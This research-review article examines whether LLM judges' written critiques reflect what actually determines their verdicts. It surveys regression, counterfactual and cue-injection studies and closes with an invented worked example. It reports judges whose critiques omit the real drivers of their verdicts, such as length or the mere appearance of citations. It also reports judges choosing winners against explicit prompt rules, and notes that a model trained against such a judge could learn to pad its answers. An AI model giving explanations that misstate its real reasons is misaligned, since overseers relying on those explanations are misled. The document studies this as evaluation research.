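A judge can write mostly about accuracy and still choose the response with the better style. An allocation of the critique across criteria wouldn't reveal this, because it only describes what the judge wrote. A critique is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the verdict. Some judges' verdicts improved under verdict-only training while their critiques got worse, which suggests that a critique may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

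Allocations are still useful despite this objection, because they show what the judge examined in writing. A developer has little reason to trust a judge on potential harm if its critiques never discuss harm. It is also useful to know when the criteria a critique discusses differ from those that decided the verdict, because people who read the critique would otherwise believe it. But detecting that difference requires a second measurement that doesn't depend on the critique's content. Researchers can estimate the weight of each criterion from many verdicts, or they can change one thing about a case and see whether the verdict changes.

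### Predicting the verdict from the judge's own scores

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on separate criteria. They used four judges and Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single output, each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave an overall verdict. A program converted all six judgments to a five-point scale.

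The researchers then fitted a linear regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the verdict in case $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the fitted weight of that criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. The regression finds the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, so that style, for example, can count for more when correctness is high. For each version, the fit is

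$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. $R^2$ is 1 if the scores predict every verdict exactly and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average. Feuer and colleagues call the higher of the two $R^2$ values schematic adherence.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
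| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), attributes the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric. That may be right, but random variation and processing failures would also lower $R^2$. When the program couldn't extract a judgment from the output, it recorded "no preference", so frequent format errors would make a judge's verdicts look unrelated to its scores. Running each case several times and averaging would show how much of the unexplained variance is random.

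A high $R^2$ is also ambiguous, because a judge can settle on a favourite early and then score every criterion to match. The scores will then predict the verdict very well without having influenced it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of model judges, warns that they often conflate distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance. The results from Arena-Hard Auto are consistent with this, as the rank correlations between criteria were above 0.93 for most pairs. Conciseness correlated less with the other criteria, partly because the judges ignored it in their overall verdicts.

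The test has to use individual verdicts, because aggregating them can hide a weak relationship with the criterion scores. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the criterion scores explained little of the individual verdicts, but $R^2$ rose to about 0.998 when the verdicts were converted into Elo-style ratings, which rank the competing models by their wins and losses.

### Fitted weights for 21 judges

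Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked for every judgment in a separate call, which reduced the risk that a verdict would influence the scores. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and asked 21 judges which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. Each judge answered every attribute question once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

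For each judge, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a choice:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each $d_k$ records which response has more of attribute $k$, each $w_k$ is that attribute's weight, and $b$ measures any general tendency to choose A. A weight of 1.1 means one step in A's favour on the attribute triples the odds that A wins.

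Fitting the weights on two halves of a judge's cases gave nearly the same values, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, depending on the judge. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.609. Some of that difference could have come from how the judges answered the attribute questions, so Cao and colleagues refitted all the weights on one shared set of attribute judgments. The correlation was then 0.575, and the weights predicted about 82% of verdicts before and after the refitting. The judges therefore appear to have different priorities, and each judge's priorities are stable.

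Surprisingly, Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gives more to instruction adherence than to correctness. A developer could compare weights like these with an averaged allocation to see whether the critiques reflect the same priorities.

Cao and colleagues found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on attributes 85.9% of the time, after excluding two judges with severe position bias. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful. But judges who chose different winners agreed less on some important attributes. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, where chance would give about 50%, so some disputes that look like different priorities are disputes about the facts.

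Listing criteria in a prompt doesn't determine how much weight a judge gives each one. In another experiment, the researchers gave judges a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted a dataset's reference labels. Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts became more accurate, but its fitted weights moved further from the target weights. A judge told to consider clarity may well write more about clarity, but the researcher still has to check whether clarity affects its choices more than before.

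### How fitted weights can mislead

Cao and colleagues stress that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Even as descriptions of behaviour, fitted weights depend on which criteria the researcher measured, how those criteria vary together and what formula combines them.

Correlated criteria make the weights imprecise. If accuracy and completeness have a correlation of 0.93 across cases, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.7 times as large as they would be with no correlation. The regression can put most of the weight on either criterion and predict the verdicts almost equally well. It is then safer to report a combined weight or to add cases where one response is more accurate and the other more complete.

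Leaving out a criterion can bias the weights on the others. If longer responses tend to be more complete and the researcher doesn't measure length, the weight on completeness will include some of the effect of length.

A linear formula can even get the order of importance wrong. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that this can happen when the true relationship is more complex and some combinations of scores are rarer than others. For example, suppose a judge gives a response 0 points if it is neither accurate nor clear, 1 if it is only clear, 3 if it is only accurate, and 10 if it is both. If we weight all four combinations equally, accuracy adds 6 points on average and clarity adds 4. Now suppose the sample contains no responses that are clear but inaccurate. A linear formula fits the other three combinations perfectly with a weight of 3 for accuracy and 7 for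 clarity, which reverses the order, and checking how well the formula fits would not reveal the mistake.

Their method assumes only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. It fits the data under that rule, penalizes departures from a linear formula, and sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. On hotel reviews, the method reduced their proxy for the error in the estimated formula by up to 69% compared with linear regression. Predictions of individual ratings improved much less, because the improvement in the formula was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. The method can't recover how a judge treats a combination of scores that never occurs in the sample.

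Finally, the scores in the regression may leave out information the judge model has. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries on four criteria and recorded the models' internal activations just before each score. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict expert ratings from a few dozen features of those activations. In most cases the probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did. For fluency, Gemma 3's agreement with the experts was −0.42 for the score and 0.56 for the probe, where 0 is chance. The fluency prompt may have caused part of the score's failure, because it asked for no formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on expert ratings. The result shows that the models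 contained useful information, but not that this information influenced any verdict.

### People's stated priorities and their ratings

People's explanations don't fully match their choices either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in an AI's responses. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

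The researchers fitted weights by comparing answers to the same message. Length had the largest weight, although the survey had no question about it. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the request and almost none for words of caution.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple text features, such as the density of numbers and names to measure factuality. People who said a quality mattered to them gave hardly any more weight to the corresponding feature. The researchers then used other participants' impressions of how well each model did on the quality. By this measure, people did favour models that were strong on the qualities they had called important.

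The same problem can arise with judges. Participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who rewards length may sincerely report rewarding information. If a judge's critiques praise thoroughness and its fitted weights favour word count, the critiques may describe an impression that length helped create. The allocation and the weights would then describe the same preference at different levels, but the critiques would still not show that padding can produce it.

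Specific comments were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. These findings are a reason to check whether a judge's specific complaints, such as "the answer is buried in 900 words", predict its verdicts better than its general remarks about helpfulness do.

### Changing a criterion

An experiment can separate influences that a regression can't. The researcher changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and runs the judge again.

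Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, did this with a judge that replaces its written critique with a short sequence of vectors. On average, its verdicts were about as accurate as those of a similar judge that wrote out its critiques, so written analysis isn't always necessary for a good verdict. They used 398 pairs of responses and three versions of each rubric: the original, one that rephrased a single criterion without changing its meaning, and one that changed that criterion to favour a particular response. The rephrased version is an important control because judges can react to wording alone.

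Changing the criterion shifted the log-odds of the favoured response by an average of 4.58, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 99%. Rephrasing had a much smaller effect.

The researchers then tested whether this effect came through the intermediate sequence. They gave the judge the original rubric together with the vectors it had produced under the changed one. The shift was still 2.75, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 94%. The sequence therefore influenced the verdict, at least in part. The changed rubric also affected the verdict directly, because the judge's preference had already shifted before it produced any of the sequence.

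The same design would work for written critiques. A researcher could take a critique written under the changed rubric, insert it after the original rubric, and let the judge give a verdict. If the verdict was the same without the inserted critique, the critique probably had little influence. But editing a rubric mainly tests whether a judge applies a criterion when told to. To measure how much weight a judge gives a criterion by default, the researcher has to change the response instead.

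### Adding an irrelevant cue

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tests how citations affect verdicts by pairing each of 400 answers with a second version that has the same content plus source titles, citation markers and similar signs of evidence. Neither version was better, so the judge should have called a tie. On the 200 pairs from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The three models almost never chose the plain version.

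Mentioning citations in an explanation can be weak evidence that they affected the verdict. On these pairs, words about sources and citations appeared in every explanation where the cited version won, but they also appeared in 96.5% of GPT-5.5's explanations of ties, compared with 40.1% of Claude's and 15.6% of DeepSeek's. A mention is therefore a fairly good sign that the citations affected DeepSeek's verdict, but almost no sign that they affected GPT-5.5's.

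Even a critique that mentions the citations may not show why the judge preferred the cited version. If it calls that version better supported, a labeller would put the sentence under factual support, and the allocation would suggest that the judge values evidence. Only comparing the cited version with an otherwise identical answer without citations shows that the judge was rewarding the appearance of evidence.

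Telling the judge to ignore the cue can also change how much weight it gives other criteria. In another test, both answers were correct, but the plain one had the more complete chain of support, and human annotators usually preferred it. When simply asked to choose the better answer, Claude chose the plain one every time and DeepSeek chose it 99.5% of the time. The researchers then told the judges to disregard citation style and length but to use real differences in support as a tiebreaker. Claude's rate fell to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79.0%, with ties making up the rest, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 99%.

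A stricter test of faithfulness gives the judge a cue that has no bearing on quality, such as a false publication date, and counts how many critiques mention its effect on the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites work by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, who use the term "unacknowledged shortcut bias" for cases where such a cue affects the verdict but the critique doesn't mention it.

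The count should cover only cases where the cue had an effect. Suppose a judge evaluates 200 pairs with and without a cue on one of the responses. Its verdict moves towards the response with the cue in 50 pairs and away from it in 10. Random variation should move verdicts equally in both directions, so the cue probably accounts for about 40 of the 50. If the critiques for six of those 50 pairs give the cue as a reason, the acknowledgment rate is at most 15%. Dividing by all 200 pairs would give 3%, which understates the rate because the cue made no difference in most of them.

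A critique that doesn't name the cue has to give some other reason. In the literary study discussed earlier, swapping the authorship labels changed both the choices and the criteria cited in the explanations. A cue like this can therefore change the allocation without appearing in it.

### Giving credit to the items of a checklist

In some checklists, the judge answers each question yes or no, and a program rejects the response if any answer is no, so how the criteria combine doesn't have to be estimated. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide responsibility for such verdicts among the criteria using the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a joint result among participants.

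The method imagines adding the checks one at a time in random order and gives credit to the check that first causes the response to fail. If $F_i$ is the set of checks that response $i$ failed, each of them is equally likely to come first, so each receives

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

and the checks that the response passed receive nothing. Credit for rejecting a flawed response counts as a catch, and credit for rejecting a good one counts as blame. A check also has a unique catch if it was the only one that a flawed response failed.

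Suppose a judge correctly rejects three flawed reports. The first fails checks 1 and 2, the second fails only check 1, and the third fails checks 2 and 3. Credit measures each check's share of the responsibility by splitting one point per report equally among the checks it fails. Check 1 receives 1.5 points, check 2 receives 1 and check 3 receives 0.5. A check's unique catches are the reports that would be accepted without it. Only check 1 has one, the second report. Deleting check 2 wouldn't change any verdict, because the first report would still fail check 1 and the third would still fail check 3.

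The distinction matters when someone revises a rubric. Asgari and colleagues had models review checklists for problems without access to human labels. Of the 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had caught something no other check caught, and only two had contributed to rejecting good responses.

The attribution is exact because a program combines the answers by a known rule, but it doesn't explain why the judge answered no. If clumsy prose leads the judge to say that a report lacks sources, the verdict is still attributed to the check on sources. The results also may not carry over to a judge that gives one overall verdict. On RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that people had checked for unsupported claims, a judge passed 41% of the faithful responses when it answered ten checks separately, and 75% when it read the same checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict. A single doubtful point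 could be enough to fail a response when the checks were answered separately, but not necessarily when the judge gave one verdict.

### When the rubric leaves the trade-off open

A judge that gives an overall verdict has to weigh the criteria against one another, and its rubric may not specify how. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with a question about how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric asks for two options, a mention of cost, a clear choice and at most 12 words, so A satisfies the first two criteria and B satisfies the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Reversing the weights makes B win by the same margin, and the rubric allows either weighting.

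Let $x$ list the differences between the responses on each criterion, with positive numbers favouring A, and let $W$ be all the sets of weights that the rubric allows. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

Unless A wins under every permitted set of weights, a verdict for A needs an additional premise about priorities. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner without stating that premise. The term doesn't imply that the judge intended to hide anything.

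Six open-weight models, without reasoning, judged 4,200 pairs of responses. Each judge received the exact result on five criteria, so it didn't have to evaluate any text. The judges were instructed in the prompt not to choose a winner when each response was better on something, and not to count which response won on more criteria. All six were right every time when one response was at least as good on everything or the two were equal. On the 1,345 pairs where each response was better on something, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge.

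Some of those choices depended on which response came first. Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, and every one favoured the response that won on more criteria. The judges had apparently applied the rule that the prompt told them not to use. Models with reasoning enabled broke the rules only twice in 9,720 conflicts on a similar test. Reasoning was less effective when the judge read real text and the rubric didn't specify a trade-off. Under those conditions, GPT-6.1-sol left out the premise behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

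A critique can therefore assess every criterion correctly and still omit the step that determined the verdict. Sorting the critique's text by criterion can't reveal a premise that was left out. A researcher can use a separate label for statements about priority, such as "accuracy matters more than brevity here", then count how many verdicts depended on such a statement when the critique didn't include one.

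### One judge's allocation beside its weights

In this invented case, a developer tests a judge for health advice on 400 pairs of responses. A labeller computes the judge's averaged allocation. People who haven't seen the critiques record which response is better on each criterion, and a program records which is longer. The developer then fits a logistic regression, coding each of these comparisons as +1 if A is ahead, −1 if B is ahead and 0 if they are equal.

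| Criterion | Share of the text | Pairs that differ | Fitted weight | Chance of winning with only this advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 10% | 2.2 | 90% |
| Completeness | 25% | 60% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Clarity | 15% | 40% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Safety | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 52% |
| Greater length | 0% | 90% | 1.1 | 75% |

Accuracy has the largest share of the critique text and the largest weight, but it decides few verdicts because the responses rarely differ on it. The text on accuracy is still needed, because the judge has to check the facts before it can rule out errors in both responses.

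The estimated weight on safety is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to show whether the judge ignores safety or gives it more weight than completeness. Only 20 pairs differ on safety, so the standard error is about 0.45 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 1.0. Ignoring safety would be alarming in a judge of health advice, so the developer should take safe responses, add a dangerous instruction to a copy of each, and measure how often the judge rejects the dangerous copy.

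Length is the clearest mismatch between the critiques and the verdicts. The critiques never mention it, yet its weight is half that of accuracy, and the two responses differ in length in nearly every pair. Suppose A is accurate, while B contains an error but is longer, more complete and clearer. The weights add up to 2.2 − 1.1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.1, so A wins 48% of the time. If length had no weight, the sum would be 1.0 and A would win 73% of the time.

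The regression doesn't prove that the judge rewards length itself. The people recorded only which response was more complete, not by how much, so length may be a proxy for the size of that difference. To test this, the developer can pad responses by repeating what they already say and have the judge compare each one with its original, in both orders. If the fitted weight reflects length itself, the padded version should win about 75% of the time. If the two versions win equally often, length was probably a proxy for something else.

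If the padded versions win, their critiques are worth reading. If the judge calls the padded answers "more thorough", some of the 25% of text about completeness would be a response to length, even though the labeller labelled every sentence correctly. A model trained with this judge could learn to pad its answers, and the critiques would describe the padding as an improvement.
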